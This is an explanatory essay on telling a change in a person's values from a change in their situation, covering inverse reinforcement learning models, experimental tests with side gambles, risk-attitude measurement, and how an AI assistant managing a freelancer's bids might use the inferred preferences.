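With one choice left, the gamble is worth ½ and the sure point is worth a. The player gambled, so a is at most ½. With two choices left, taking two sure points is worth 1, while gambling first is worth ¾ + b/2. The player was cautious there, so b is at most ½. Every combination within those limits is feasible. Setting a = b = 0 describes a player who cares only about the target, while a = 0.4 describes one who would be fairly content with a near miss. When both equal ½, utility is a straight line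 and the player doesn't care about the target at all. That utility fits only because the two options have the same average, which makes every choice equally good, so it is feasible without predicting anything.

The differences matter as soon as the odds change. Suppose the gamble pays 2 points only 30 per cent of the time. With one choice left and a gap of 2, a player with a = 0 still gambles, while one with a = 0.4 takes the sure point. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that, in some environments, two utilities can explain the observed behaviour equally well but share no best behaviour once the odds or the rewards change. Imitation is also unsafe, because behaviour that is nearly optimal under one feasible utility can be far from optimal under another.

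Observing the same person in several environments narrows the feasible set, because a utility must explain the choices in all of them. If the gamble's chance of paying 2 points is p, the player with one choice left should gamble when p is above a and take the sure point when it is below. Observing the player's choices at six well-chosen values of p would determine a to within 0.01. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the utility is unique if the observer knows every best way of behaving under every possible set of odds and rewards, and if there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. No one can observe that much, so the theorem shows that variety helps in principle, but not how much a real study would need.

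The theorem also assumes that the player has the same utility in every environment. If the player's taste changes between environments, there may be no single utility that fits all the choices. That would be evidence against fixed values, although ordinary mistakes would have the same effect. It would be worse if some utility still fit and the observer mistook it for a stable preference.

### Two algorithms and fifteen colleagues

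Because real data are limited, both of Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms accept utilities that fit approximately. The first, CATY-UL, tests a utility that the observer proposes. For each environment, it calculates the best average result the person could have achieved under that utility and subtracts the result of the person's actual behaviour. It then adds up these shortfalls, and the utility passes if the sum is below a chosen limit. For example, suppose the observer proposes a = 0 and b = 0.8 for the player. With two choices left and a gap of 2, the best the player could do is 1.15, by gambling first, but the player's sure points are worth only 1. The shortfall is 0.15, so the utility passes if the limit is 0.2 and fails if it is 0.1.

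The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a utility function that fits. It starts with a guess, works out the best behaviour under that guess, and compares the totals this would produce with those the person reached. It then raises the utility of totals the person reached more often than predicted and lowers the utility of those reached less often. Finally, it corrects the curve so that utility never falls as the total rises, and repeats the process. Both algorithms round the rewards because the number of possible totals could otherwise grow exponentially with the number of choices.

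Lazzati and Metelli tried the model on 15 members of their lab. The task had five choices and four levels, starting at the second-lowest level. At each choice, a person could stay put for a standard payment, give up the payment for a one-in-three chance of moving up a level, or take double the payment with a one-in-five risk of dropping a level. The standard payment was 30 euros at the starting level and 500 at the top. The participants said what they would do at various levels, steps and amounts earned so far. For 10 of the 15, the answer depended on past earnings even when the level and the number of choices left were the same.

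This is good evidence that the state should include earnings, but much weaker evidence that utility is fixed, because the house-money effect would also make choices depend on past earnings. There were also few participants, and they described their choices without experiencing the results.

A further comparison measured the participants' average shortfall from the best possible result under three utilities: 28 per cent under a straight line, 13 per cent under a risk-averse square-root curve and 45 per cent under a risk-prone squared curve. Lazzati and Metelli take this as support for the square-root curve over the risk-neutral straight line. But the same earnings give a smaller percentage shortfall on a flatter curve. Someone who always earned 72 per cent of the best total would have a shortfall of 28 per cent on the straight line, 15 per cent on the square root and 48 per cent on the square,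 which is close to the participants' results.

They also estimated each participant's own utility by asking what chance of winning 5,000 euros would be as good as a given sure amount. Under these utilities the average shortfall was 22 per cent, larger than under the generic square root utility. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot apply a utility for single gambles to a series of choices. If so, a utility measured in one-off gambles may poorly predict how someone will behave near a deadline.

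### What the fixed-values model takes for granted

The method requires the observer to know the rewards in advance. For the seller, the observer would have to know that the reward is euros of sales rather than, say, the number of customers kept. The method also assumes that the person knows the odds and plans perfectly. Lazzati and Metelli describe learning the rewards and the utility together as the more interesting problem, and leave it for later work.

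An all-or-nothing target doesn't quite fit the model either. Lazzati and Metelli define utilities as continuous and strictly increasing, so a slightly larger total is always slightly better, whereas the seller's bonus jumps from zero to the full amount at 100,000 euros. A steep curve can approximate that jump, but the algorithms limit the steepness. In the experiments with TRACTOR-UL, the limit meant that utility could rise from its minimum to its maximum only over at least a tenth of the range of possible totals. If the seller's sales could be anywhere between 0 and 200,000 euros, the rise would take at least 20,000 euros, or four sure deals. TRACTOR-UL does allow flat stretches, so it can represent a seller who doesn't care about sales far below the target, but it would turn the jump at the target into a gradual rise.

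Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, keep values fixed in another way. They infer a reward machine from behaviour, so the observer would not need to know the reward beforehand. A reward machine is a small set of rules that tracks what has happened so far and sets the reward accordingly. It could reward the seller only at the moment sales cross 100,000, so it could represent the target exactly.

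### Goals that drift

The other family of models lets the reward function itself change. Much of this work comes from neuroscience, where researchers want to know what an animal is after from one minute to the next. In 2022, Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow proposed dynamic IRL, on the grounds that fatigue, satiation and curiosity can change an animal's goals. The reward at time t is

r_t(s) = w₁(t)g₁(s) + w₂(t)g₂(s) + …

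Each g is a goal map, which assigns a value to every place the animal could be, such as a high value at the water spout. Each weight w is how much that goal matters at the time. The maps stay the same, while the weights follow a random walk, so each weight equals its previous value plus a small random change.

For the seller, one map might reward steady orders and another big wins. If the seller takes sure deals until the 25th and long shots afterwards, and the state includes neither the gap nor the date, the weight on big wins has to rise. Because the model penalizes large changes, the weight will probably start rising before the 25th. The estimate would then show the seller's preference for large orders growing gradually and disappearing early the next month.

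Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*. They first learn a set of "motifs", or reusable components of behaviour, from how an animal's actions change its position or posture. They then estimate weights for how strongly each motif contributes at each moment. These weights initially describe how good each action is overall, including its later consequences, so Wang and colleagues subtract the expected later value to recover the immediate reward. In principle, this could separate the seller's liking for long shots from their usefulness, which lies entirely in what happens later. But it can do so only if the state contains the facts that make long shots useful. Otherwise, the method counts the bonus as part of the immediate reward.

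### Goals that switch

Other researchers think that goals change abruptly. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that an animal has a few reward functions, called intentions, and follows one at a time, with a fixed probability of switching to another at each step. Their algorithm starts by guessing the rewards. It then estimates which intention probably produced each action, uses those estimates to update the rewards and switching probabilities, and repeats the last two steps.

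This model predicted behaviour better than dynamic IRL in a simulated grid and in data from mice exploring a maze. Zhu and colleagues conclude that intentions change in steps rather than smoothly. The comparison is less decisive than that suggests, because the simulated agent switched abruptly, which favoured their model. In the simulation, their method also did better when both models had a single, unchanging intention, so part of its advantage came from how it estimates rewards.

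Such a model would probably represent the seller as switching between a "steady" intention and a "bold" one. If every month has 20 sure deals followed by five long shots, the best-fitting chance of switching from steady to bold is about 1 in 20 per appointment, and the chance of switching back is 1 in 5. These rates match the averages but not the timing of the switches. The model gives a 37 per cent chance that the seller has turned bold by the tenth appointment, which the real seller never does.

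Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) address this weakness in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*. Their model uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of its inputs, to estimate the current intention from the whole history of states and actions. They tested it on a simulated agent that became more likely to give up its goal each time it hit a barrier, and the estimated intentions followed the hidden count of barrier hits.

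They also used it on ten mice with restricted access to water. The mice explored a dark maze for seven hours, and a spout at one end gave water at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, the model found what Sheng and colleagues call water-seeking, homing and exploring. It gave the mice's moves a typical probability of about 52 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for an earlier switching model. (The network reads each move before assigning an intention to it, so unless the scoring allowed for this, the figure may be too favourable.)

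A mouse that leaves the spout after drinking may still want water just as much. It can't get more for 90 seconds, so even with a constant desire for water it might well spend that time elsewhere. If the state included the time since the last drink, a fixed reward could explain at least some of these switches. Sheng and colleagues note that the spout's delay makes the reward depend on history, but their model still represents the result as a change of intention.

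The same thing could happen with the seller, and a better network would make it harder to notice. The network could learn from the history to track sales and appointments, and so predict the exact day of the switch to long shots. Its predictions would be excellent because it had computed the gap and the time left, but its output would still represent the switch as a change in the seller's goals.

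A better fit also does not show how many goals there are. In the mouse data, going from one intention to six raised the typical probability that the model assigned to each move from 42 to 59 per cent, even on sequences it had not trained on. Sheng and colleagues settled on three partly because the maze has two obvious goals and three intentions were easy to interpret. Using three intentions is a sensible way to describe the behaviour, but it is not independent evidence that the mouse has three sets of values.

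### Allowing as few changes as possible

With no limits, a time-varying reward can explain anything. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, set this out for a standard model of noisy choice in which a person picks better actions more often. One reward that always works is

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s),

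where π_t(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s at time t. If the player takes the sure point 95 per cent of the time with two choices left, its reward is log 0.95, or −0.05, and the gamble's is log 0.05, or −3.0. With one choice left, the two numbers simply swap places. The formula fits perfectly because it restates the behaviour as a reward.

Shehab and colleagues get a more informative result by looking for the reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each stretch for as long as one constant reward can explain it before starting a new one. They prove that this minimizes the number of changes and that the computing time stays manageable.

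The answer still depends on whether the state includes the player's points. The algorithm needs one change of reward between the first choice and the last if the points are left out, but none if they are included, because a constant reward for crossing the target then explains both choices. One of the paper's illustrations has the same ambiguity. An agent exploring a grid gets "thirsty", so its reward switches to reaching water. If the state included thirst, the agent could instead have a constant preference for drinking when thirsty.

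The method also needs a lot of data. In a simulation with 25 grid squares, 50 time steps and five true changes, it needed 8 million recorded sequences to find all the changes reliably. With 1 million it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 it found about one. When data are scarce, the method reports too few changes because a simpler reward still fits the observations. A seller's sales records might cover only a few dozen months, so finding no change in them would be very weak evidence that none occurred.

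### What happens when the state is incomplete

The models produce different errors, depending on which facts are missing. We add a third situation to the player's record, in which the gap is 1, one choice is left, and the player takes the sure point. The table shows what an observer would see.

| Facts in the state | What the player seems to do | Likely reading if goals drift | Likely reading if goals switch |
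|---|---|---|---|
| Gap and choices left | Chooses consistently in each situation | No drift needed | No switch needed |
| Gap only | With a gap of 2, sometimes plays safe and sometimes gambles | A growing taste for gambling during the round | A bold goal that takes over on the last choice |
| Choices left only | On the last choice, sometimes plays safe and sometimes gambles | A taste that rises and falls from round to round | A bold goal in some rounds but not in others |
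| Neither | Mixes the two options | A taste that keeps fluctuating | Frequent changes of goal, or one goal and many errors |

Fixed-values models go wrong differently. Suppose an observer using Lazzati and Metelli's model thinks the player has two choices left when there is really only one. The player gambles with a gap of 2, which is the right way to reach the target with one choice left but the wrong way with two. In the terms used earlier, the observer can make the gamble strictly better only by setting b above ½. The observer would conclude that the player badly wants points beyond the target, when the player doesn't want them at all.

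### Separating preferences from beliefs

Economists have worked on much the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. A survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compares the economists' methods with IRL. Both fields model people as maximising expected reward in an MDP, and often arrive at the same formula for choice probabilities, in which people are more likely to choose better options but not certain to.

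Economists usually assume that the person always picks the best option and that choices look random because the observer sees only part of the state. In IRL, the randomness is often part of the person's behaviour. The economists' assumption is right for the player, whose choices follow a strict rule even if they look random to someone who doesn't record the gap and how many choices are left.

The two fields also have different aims. IRL researchers mostly want to train systems that behave as people would like. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved its recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent. Recommending good routes doesn't require knowing whether a late driver's values have changed. Economists more often want to predict what people will do under conditions that have never existed. Denmark,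 for example, had taxed new cars heavily for so long that researchers couldn't predict the effect of a tax cut from past behaviour alone, so Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and then simulated the cut. An employer who wants to move the seller's deadline for the first time has a similar problem.

Beliefs make the fitting harder, because in these models people act on the outcomes they expect. With a gap of 2 and one choice left, the player gambles if the chance of winning seems higher than a, the value of a near miss. An observer who sees the player gamble, and assumes the player knows the true chance of 50 per cent, will infer that a is below 0.5. But a player with a = 0.7 who wrongly puts the chance at 80 per cent would also gamble. If that player learned the true odds and stopped gambling, it would look like a change of taste, as it could with the hockey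 coaches.

Rawat and Rust describe the general difficulty as an identification problem, meaning that many reward functions can account for the same behaviour. Uncertainty about beliefs increases the number of reward functions that fit. The seller's sales forecasts would help to rule some out.

### Preference drift in language models

Developers of language models have begun to face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) criticises the usual practice of training one reward model on everyone's comparisons, because preferences differ between people and change over time. Direct preference optimisation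 trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts this method to preferences that drift.

A simple way to keep up with drift is to give older choices less weight. Suppose a learner halves the weight of each of the seller's choices every week, and the seller makes the same number of choices each week. After three weeks of sure deals and one of long shots, long shots make up 25 per cent of the choices but 53 per cent of the weight. On the 1st of the next month, the learner would expect the seller to prefer long shots, just when the seller goes back to sure deals. Something similar could happen with a programmer who likes thorough answers early in a project and quick fixes the night before a deadline. If the conversation never mentions the deadline, the two sets of comparisons contradict each other, and giving more weight to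 recent ones teaches the model to offer quick fixes.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proposes inferring the current reward from a few examples of a person's preferences, without retraining. Choices between two answers don't provide enough information on their own, so the paper adds response times and proves that these make the reward identifiable within its model. This makes sense if people decide faster when one option is much better, as Jarecki and Rieskamp's players did. But in the player's case, both explanations predict the same response times if speed depends on the size of the advantage, because the exponents 0.585 and 1.585 give the better option the same advantage as the fixed target does.

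RLHF usually collects people's judgments straight away, before they have acted on an answer and seen what happens. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for following how users' evaluations develop. That would show when people change their minds, but the reason could still be unclear. Someone who approves of a business plan in March and regrets it in June may have come to want something else, or may just have learned that the plan failed.

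### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | What the observer has to supply | What counts as a change of values | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility over total reward | Rewards, odds, number of choices and earnings so far | None within the model; a change shows up only if no single utility fits | Turns a false belief or a missing fact into a wrongly shaped utility |
| Smoothly varying goals | States and actions in order, and the number of goals | Any movement in the weights | Reads an approaching deadline as a growing taste |
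| Switching goals | States and actions in order, and the number of goals | A move from one reward function to another | Labels a new situation as a new goal |
| Fewest changes of reward | Odds and a very large number of repeated sequences | A point beyond which one constant reward no longer fits | Misses real changes when data are scarce, and finds false ones when the state is incomplete |
| Dynamic discrete choice | States, actions, and an account of what people believe | A difference between rewards estimated for different periods | Mistakes a change of belief for a change of preference |
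| Giving recent choices more weight | Dated choices or comparisons | Recent choices that differ from older ones | Forgets preferences that will soon apply again |

An observer can check for some of these errors by fitting a changing-values model twice, first without the gap and the time left, and then with both. If the drift or the switches disappear in the second fit, they probably reflected the player's situation. If they remain, the observer has a reason to look for a change of taste, provided that the player knew the gap, the time left and the odds. Even if they disappear completely, the player may have had a taste for gambling that came and went with the gap, because including the gap would remove that pattern too.

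## Choosing tests that separate the explanations

A player who is 2 points short of a target with one choice left will gamble if they care only about reaching it, but also if being behind or short of time has made them like risk more. To find out which explanation is true, an experimenter has to change something that matters under only one of them.

### Four changes to the same situation

One test is to give the player back a lost choice. The player is still 2 points short, but can now close the gap by taking the sure point on both remaining choices. A player with a fixed target therefore goes back to the sure point.

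The experimenter can instead lower the target by one point. The player still has one choice left but now needs only 1 point, which the sure option guarantees and the gamble gives half the time.

The experimenter can add a side gamble without changing the game. Just before the last choice, the player is offered either 1 euro for certain or an even chance of 0 or 2 euros. The money doesn't count as points, so the target gives the player no reason to choose differently than on any other day. The experimenter can also make the offer after the round, when no deadline remains.

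In the table, a player is behind when the gap is larger than the number of choices left. "Baseline" means how often the player took the side gamble before playing for any target.

| Situation | Fixed target | Temporary taste, caused by having one choice left | Temporary taste, caused by being behind | Lasting taste | Pure error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 2, one choice left | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Half and half |
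| Lost choice given back | Sure point | Sure point | Sure point | Gamble | Half and half |
| Target lowered by one | Sure point | Gamble | Sure point | Gamble | Half and half |
| Side gamble before the last choice | Baseline | Above baseline | Above baseline | Above baseline | Half and half |
| Side gamble after the deadline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Above baseline | Half and half |

Giving back a choice can provide evidence against a lasting taste for risk, but not against one caused by urgency. That taste could fade as soon as the time is restored, and the player would return to the sure point just as someone with a fixed target would. Lowering the target is more informative because it leaves the urgency in place and removes only the reason to gamble. But the player is then no longer behind, so this test can't detect a taste that comes from being behind. The side gamble can, because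 the player is still behind and still on the last choice.

The side gamble can also detect a weaker taste. Suppose the bonus is worth 10 euros to the player and the thrill of gambling is worth 1 euro. With the lost choice given back, gambling first costs a quarter of the bonus on average, or 2.50 euros. With the target lowered, it costs 5 euros. The player takes the sure point both times, although the taste is real. The side gamble costs nothing on average, so a taste worth 1 euro can show. (The table assumes a taste strong enough to outweigh the target.)

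Making the target unreachable would be a poorer substitute, because a player who follows the rule of thumb that Jarecki and Rieskamp tested may still gamble out of habit.

Both offers of euros need a baseline. Without one, an experimenter who sees a player gamble half the time can't tell whether they always did. A player who takes the sure euro 80% of the time at baseline, and just as often when 2 points behind, has shown no new taste for risk. A drop to 30% when behind would show one. Some players should go through the same sequence without a target, to check whether practice alone makes people gamble more.

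A manager could run similar tests on the seller, who is 10,000 euros short with one appointment left. The manager could add an appointment or cut the target by 5,000 euros. The manager could also offer a side gamble, a choice between a sure 50-euro voucher and a one-in-four chance of a 200-euro voucher, and repeat the offer early the next month. Neither voucher would count as sales.

### How the evidence adds up

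Suppose two models favour opposite options in every test, each with 80% probability. Each result is 0.8/0.2, or 4, times as likely under the model that predicted it as under the other. These ratios multiply across independent results, so four results in one model's favour turn even odds into 4⁴, or 256, to 1. If the probability is 60%, the ratio is only 1.5, and four results give odds of about 5 to 1. Someone who initially thought the other model ten times as likely would now favour this one by about 26 to 1 with the 80% predictions, but would still favour the other by about 2 to 1 with the 60% predictions.

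An experimenter also shouldn't expect four successes in four tests. At 80%, even the correct model is wrong about one choice in five, and each miss cancels a success. Reaching 256 to 1 therefore takes about 7 tests at 80%, and nearly 70 at 60%. A few tests in which one option is much better give more evidence than many in which the options are close.

A test on which two models agree leaves the odds between them unchanged. If a player goes through all four tests once and behaves exactly as a fixed target predicts, the odds at 80% are 256 to 1 in favor of the fixed target over a lasting taste. They are only 16 to 1 over a taste caused by having one choice left, because only two of the tests separate those two models, and 4 to 1 over a taste caused by being behind. Any additional tests should be side gambles.

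The multiplication also requires independent results. A single misreading of the instructions may lead a player to give four misleading answers. Running the tests on different days and changing their wording makes this less likely.

### Letting the answers choose the next question

A learner can choose its questions as it goes. Suppose it gives a 45% chance to a fixed target, 45% to a taste caused by having one choice left, and 10% to a lasting taste, and the player makes no errors. If the learner gives back a lost choice, the player will probably take a sure point, which rules out the lasting taste but leaves the two main candidates equally likely. Lowering the target is the better question because either answer rules out one of the main candidates.

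Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, turn this into a general method, with automated financial advisers in mind. The learner starts with a list of candidate risk attitudes. After each answer, it calculates each candidate's regret, which is how much worse the chosen option was than the best one for someone with that attitude. It weights each candidate by e^(−kR), where R is the candidate's total regret so far and k sets how quickly the weight shifts to candidates with low regret.

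Suppose one candidate ranks options only by their average loss and another only by the average loss in the worst half of outcomes. The learner asks the person to choose between a sure loss of s and a gamble with an even chance of losing 0 or 8. The gamble is equivalent to a sure loss of 4 under the first candidate and 8 under the second, so they rank the options differently whenever s is between 4 and 8. Cheng and colleagues measure how well a question separates two candidates by multiplying the regret each assigns to the other's preferred option. This product is (s − 4)(8 − s), which is largest when s is 6. If the person then takes the sure loss, the regret is 2 under the first candidate and 0 under the second. With k at 1, that choice multiplies the odds of the second candidate over the first by e², or about 7.4.

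In simulations with 36 candidates, the learner needed up to 5,000 rounds to identify the true attitude when it picked questions at random. It was much faster when it picked questions that separated the two leading candidates, or that separated pairs of candidates well on average.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that for any two different attitudes in their model, some choice problem separates them, provided that there are at least three outcomes of different value. With only two, everyone picks the option with the smaller chance of the worse outcome. A player who cares only about the target faces only two outcomes, success or failure, in every round. Their choices in the game therefore reveal nothing about their general attitude to risk. The side gamble can reveal that attitude because it has three outcomes: 0, 1 and 2 euros.

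Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar with simulated agents in mazes. Before each demonstration, their learner chose one of 100 mazes in which to watch the agent. It learned the agent's rewards as well from 20 demonstrations as a second learner, which went through the mazes in turn, did from 100. The first learner often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any of its goals. In those mazes the agent wandered evenly, which showed that it had no preference among the squares that weren't goals.

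*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same principle to a robot that shows a person two possible movements and asks which they prefer. The robot picks the pair whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about what the person values. This may not be the pair whose answer is hardest to predict. If the person would choose at random under every candidate explanation, their answer would be as unpredictable as possible but wouldn't help the robot tell the explanations apart.

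### When the true explanation is missing from the list

A learner that chooses its own questions can also become confident in a wrong answer. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, simulated people who chose according to prospect theory and a learner that assumed expected utility. After 100 questions, the learner's predictions across the full set of 200 gambles were worse when it had picked the questions that looked most informative than when it had asked at random. When its assumption was correct, picking its own questions did no harm and sped up learning. A learner that picks its questions tends to sample only part of the range of gambles, and a wrong model fitted to that part can predict choices in the rest badly.

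Cheng and colleagues got a more encouraging result. When the true attitude wasn't on the list, their learner settled on the nearest candidate, but it didn't settle on any when the questions were random. However, the missing attitude lay halfway between two listed ones. Sloman and colleagues tested a harder case, in which no version of the assumed theory could reproduce the simulated people's behavior. They also found that the harm generally grew with the size of the mismatch.

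The mismatch could be large for a player whose taste changes under pressure. The list of candidates has to include changing tastes, because a learner that considers only fixed attitudes may settle on one that describes the player neither when calm nor when pressed. Sloman and colleagues also suggest assuming that people choose less consistently than the model implies, and mixing in some exploratory questions. Assuming more noise means that the same number of answers supports a weaker conclusion. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) concentrates on experiments planned in advance, partly because a wrong model can do more damage when the questions adapt. A sensible compromise is to give everyone the same four tests and choose only the later questions adaptively.

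People may also answer strategically if they notice that their answers affect later questions. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, offered 658 children and adolescents a choice between a sure amount and a lottery. They raised the sure amount whenever a participant chose the lottery, so participants could have earned more by pretending to like lotteries. Schneider and Sutter found no sign of this, but a seller has more at stake. If taking long shots leads the manager to add appointments or cut the target, the seller has a new reason to take them.

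### How far to trust a measured risk attitude

The baseline is only as reliable as the method used to measure it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reviews such methods for developers who want AI agents to take risks as their users would. It advises against relying on choices between hypothetical lotteries. These choices are demanding, the results depend on the method and the context, and people avoid risk more when real money is at stake than they expect to.

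One proposal is to begin by asking people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. An agent would place the user in one of five broad classes, then adjust to their behaviour and feedback within one domain, such as booking flights. Watching what people do has the advantage of showing the right kind of choices. But an observer may not know which options the person considered, and may wrongly assume they rejected some that they never looked at.

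Newer evidence supports the preference for self-reports in one respect, their higher reliability. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from 579,114 people on 358 measures of risk attitudes. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, at 0.61 for self-reported willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as lottery choices. If errors in separate sessions are independent, a researcher would have to average about five sessions of tasks to match the reliability of the self-reports.

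But the two kinds of measure are only weakly correlated, at about 0.1 or less. The self-reports may be steadier without measuring what the tasks are meant to measure. Schneider and Sutter's results suggest one reason. They paid participants for one of their choices and measured both ordinary risk aversion and prudence, which includes a preference for facing a risk when one is better off. Prudence was strongly related to health-related behaviour such as excessive smartphone use, but risk aversion wasn't. Answers to the usual survey question were related to everyday behaviour because they reflected prudence and a similar trait as well as risk aversion. Combining these traits helps to predict what people do, but makes it harder to tell what has changed if someone's answer changes.

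Low reliability is also less of a problem for the four tests because they compare people with themselves, while Bagaïni and colleagues' figures describe how consistently a measure distinguishes one person from another. A task on which nearly everyone chooses alike ranks people poorly, but it can still reveal a large shift if they all start to gamble when behind.

The case against unpaid choices has weakened. In *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments*, Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2022) gave four standard tasks to private investors, professional investors and students, and found no significant difference between paid and unpaid choices. Unpaid side gambles might therefore seem good enough.

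*Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) explains that payment can change how people respond to a situation without changing their average behaviour. Suppose that paid players take the side gamble 20% of the time at baseline and 60% when behind, while unpaid players take it 40% of the time in both situations. Both groups average 40%, but only the paid group takes more risks when behind. To find out whether payment affects this change, an experimenter has to vary both the payment and the situation. When Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied payment along with something else, the effect of payment on the average often poorly predicted its effect on the difference between conditions, and sometimes had the opposite sign.

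The wording and format of the questions also affect the results. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that measured attitudes to risk vary systematically with the measurement procedure. A baseline from a questionnaire and a later result from real choices could therefore differ even if the person hadn't changed.

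A paid task, repeated in the same form with the same person, is the safer choice for the four tests. Rethink Priorities' advice is reasonable for giving a new assistant a rough first idea of its user, but it suits this problem less well. Someone who moves from 4 to 6 on the scale stays in the same class, and a question about risk in general can't show whether a person gambles only when behind.

### How the tests can mislead

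A player may have a second, unrecorded target. Suppose the experimenter lowers the target from 10 points to 9, but the player still wants 10, perhaps to beat a friend. With 8 points and one choice left, the player gambles, which looks like a taste for risk. One sign of a hidden target is that the player's choices on the side gamble stay at baseline. Another is that the player becomes cautious at the same total in every round, wherever the experimenter sets the official target.

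Points that carry over into the next round have a similar effect, because they give the player a reason to want more than the target. If the player gets a lost choice back, it becomes better to gamble first when each extra point is worth more than half as much as reaching the target. If the target is lowered instead, each extra point has to be worth more than reaching the target, assuming that a near miss is worth nothing. A player who gambles in the first case but not the second may therefore be saving points for the next round. If so, the gambling should stop in the last round. Carrying points over also makes the test after the deadline unreliable if a new round, with its own gap, has already begun.

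A player may take the side gamble to make up for an expected loss, for example if they are about to lose a 10-euro bonus and the gamble pays 0 or 20 euros. Smaller prizes make this less likely, and varying their size helps to detect it. A general taste for gambling should appear across most prize sizes, whereas someone who wants to recover 10 euros will become keener once the gamble can pay that much.

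Misjudging the odds affects a player's choices less in the game than in the side gamble. Someone who thinks the gamble wins 80% of the time should still take the sure point when it guarantees the target, but would value the side gamble at 1.60 euros and take it over a sure euro. If the mistake is constant, it also raises the baseline and cancels out, but not if the player starts to feel lucky, or due for a win, only when behind. The experimenter can ask the player to estimate the odds at baseline and again just before the side gamble, and can let the player toss a coin to settle the gamble.

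### When only past records exist

Often an experiment isn't possible, and the observer has only records of past behaviour. Sometimes the same changes happen by chance. For example, a customer may move a meeting forward, giving the seller an extra appointment, or a late payment for an old order may reduce the gap overnight. The observer can compare the seller's choices just before and after such events with choices in similar months without them.

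Whether the comparison is fair depends on what caused the event. It is fair if the customer moved the meeting for private reasons. But if the manager added the appointment because the seller was behind and visibly anxious, the extra appointments will fall in the months when the seller is most anxious.

A change in the bonus scheme can provide a stronger test. If the company switches from a monthly to a quarterly bonus, a seller with a fixed target should stop taking long shots at the end of January and February, unless they are already far behind for the quarter. A seller whose taste for risk comes with the end of the month should keep taking them. But a taste for risk caused by being behind would move to the end of the quarter, just as the response to a fixed target would.

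To tell a change in the seller's taste for risk from a response to the bonus scheme, the observer needs a gamble that arises in the seller's ordinary work but doesn't count toward the bonus, such as sales of a product the scheme excludes. If the seller also takes more long shots with that product when behind on the bonus, and its odds and commission haven't changed, a change in taste becomes more likely.

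Many records contain nothing of this kind, and a longer record of the same situations doesn't fix this. Villin and colleagues show that, in their setting, more demonstrations reduce the error only for the parts of a reward that affect behaviour in the available environments. The rest of the error remains until the learner observes the agent in a new environment. If every recorded sale counts towards the bonus, the two explanations, a fixed target and a taste for gambling when behind, may still be equally likely after twenty years of sales.

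## What an assistant should do with the answer

Suppose an AI assistant manages a freelance designer's bids. Small jobs pay 100 euros, and the designer always gets them. Large contracts pay 400 euros, and the designer gets one in four. Both average 100 euros a bid, and the designer has time for ten bids a month. The rent is 800 euros, so ten small jobs cover it with 200 euros to spare.

This month the freelancer did seven small jobs and then spent 300 euros on a laptop repair. They are now 400 euros short with three bids left before the rent is due, and have started telling the assistant to bid on large contracts. Three small jobs would leave them 100 euros short. One large contract would close the gap, and the chance of winning at least one with three bids is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 per cent.

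### The right bid under each explanation

If the freelancer still just wants to pay the rent, the assistant should keep that goal and recalculate the risk before every bid. It should bid on large contracts until it wins one, then go back to small jobs next month. If it had stored "prefers small jobs" as a fixed trait, it would bid on small jobs this week, and the chance of paying the rent would fall from 58 per cent to zero. Treating this week's large bids as a new preference would also be a mistake. If the assistant spent all ten of next month's bids on large contracts, the freelancer would have a 24 per cent chance of missing the rent, when small jobs would have paid it for certain.

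If the freelancer has come to prefer large contracts for good, the assistant should follow the new taste, within limits. Suppose missing the rent costs 500 euros in fees and trouble. Ten large bids then cost about 122 euros on average, so they are worthwhile only if the freelancer values each one at least 12 euros more than a small job. The assistant can also satisfy the taste more cheaply by putting the first two bids of the month toward large contracts, since eight small jobs cover the rent. A win replaces four small jobs, so those four bids can go to large contracts too.

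When a freelancer chooses bids hastily, an assistant should point out the mistake rather than copy it. Suppose the freelancer is 300 euros short of the rent with three bids left, so that three small jobs are enough. Someone who picks bids at random will pay the rent only about 46 per cent of the time, and so will an assistant that copies them. If the freelancer overrates the chance of winning a large contract, the assistant should show them how often past bids succeeded and then let them choose.

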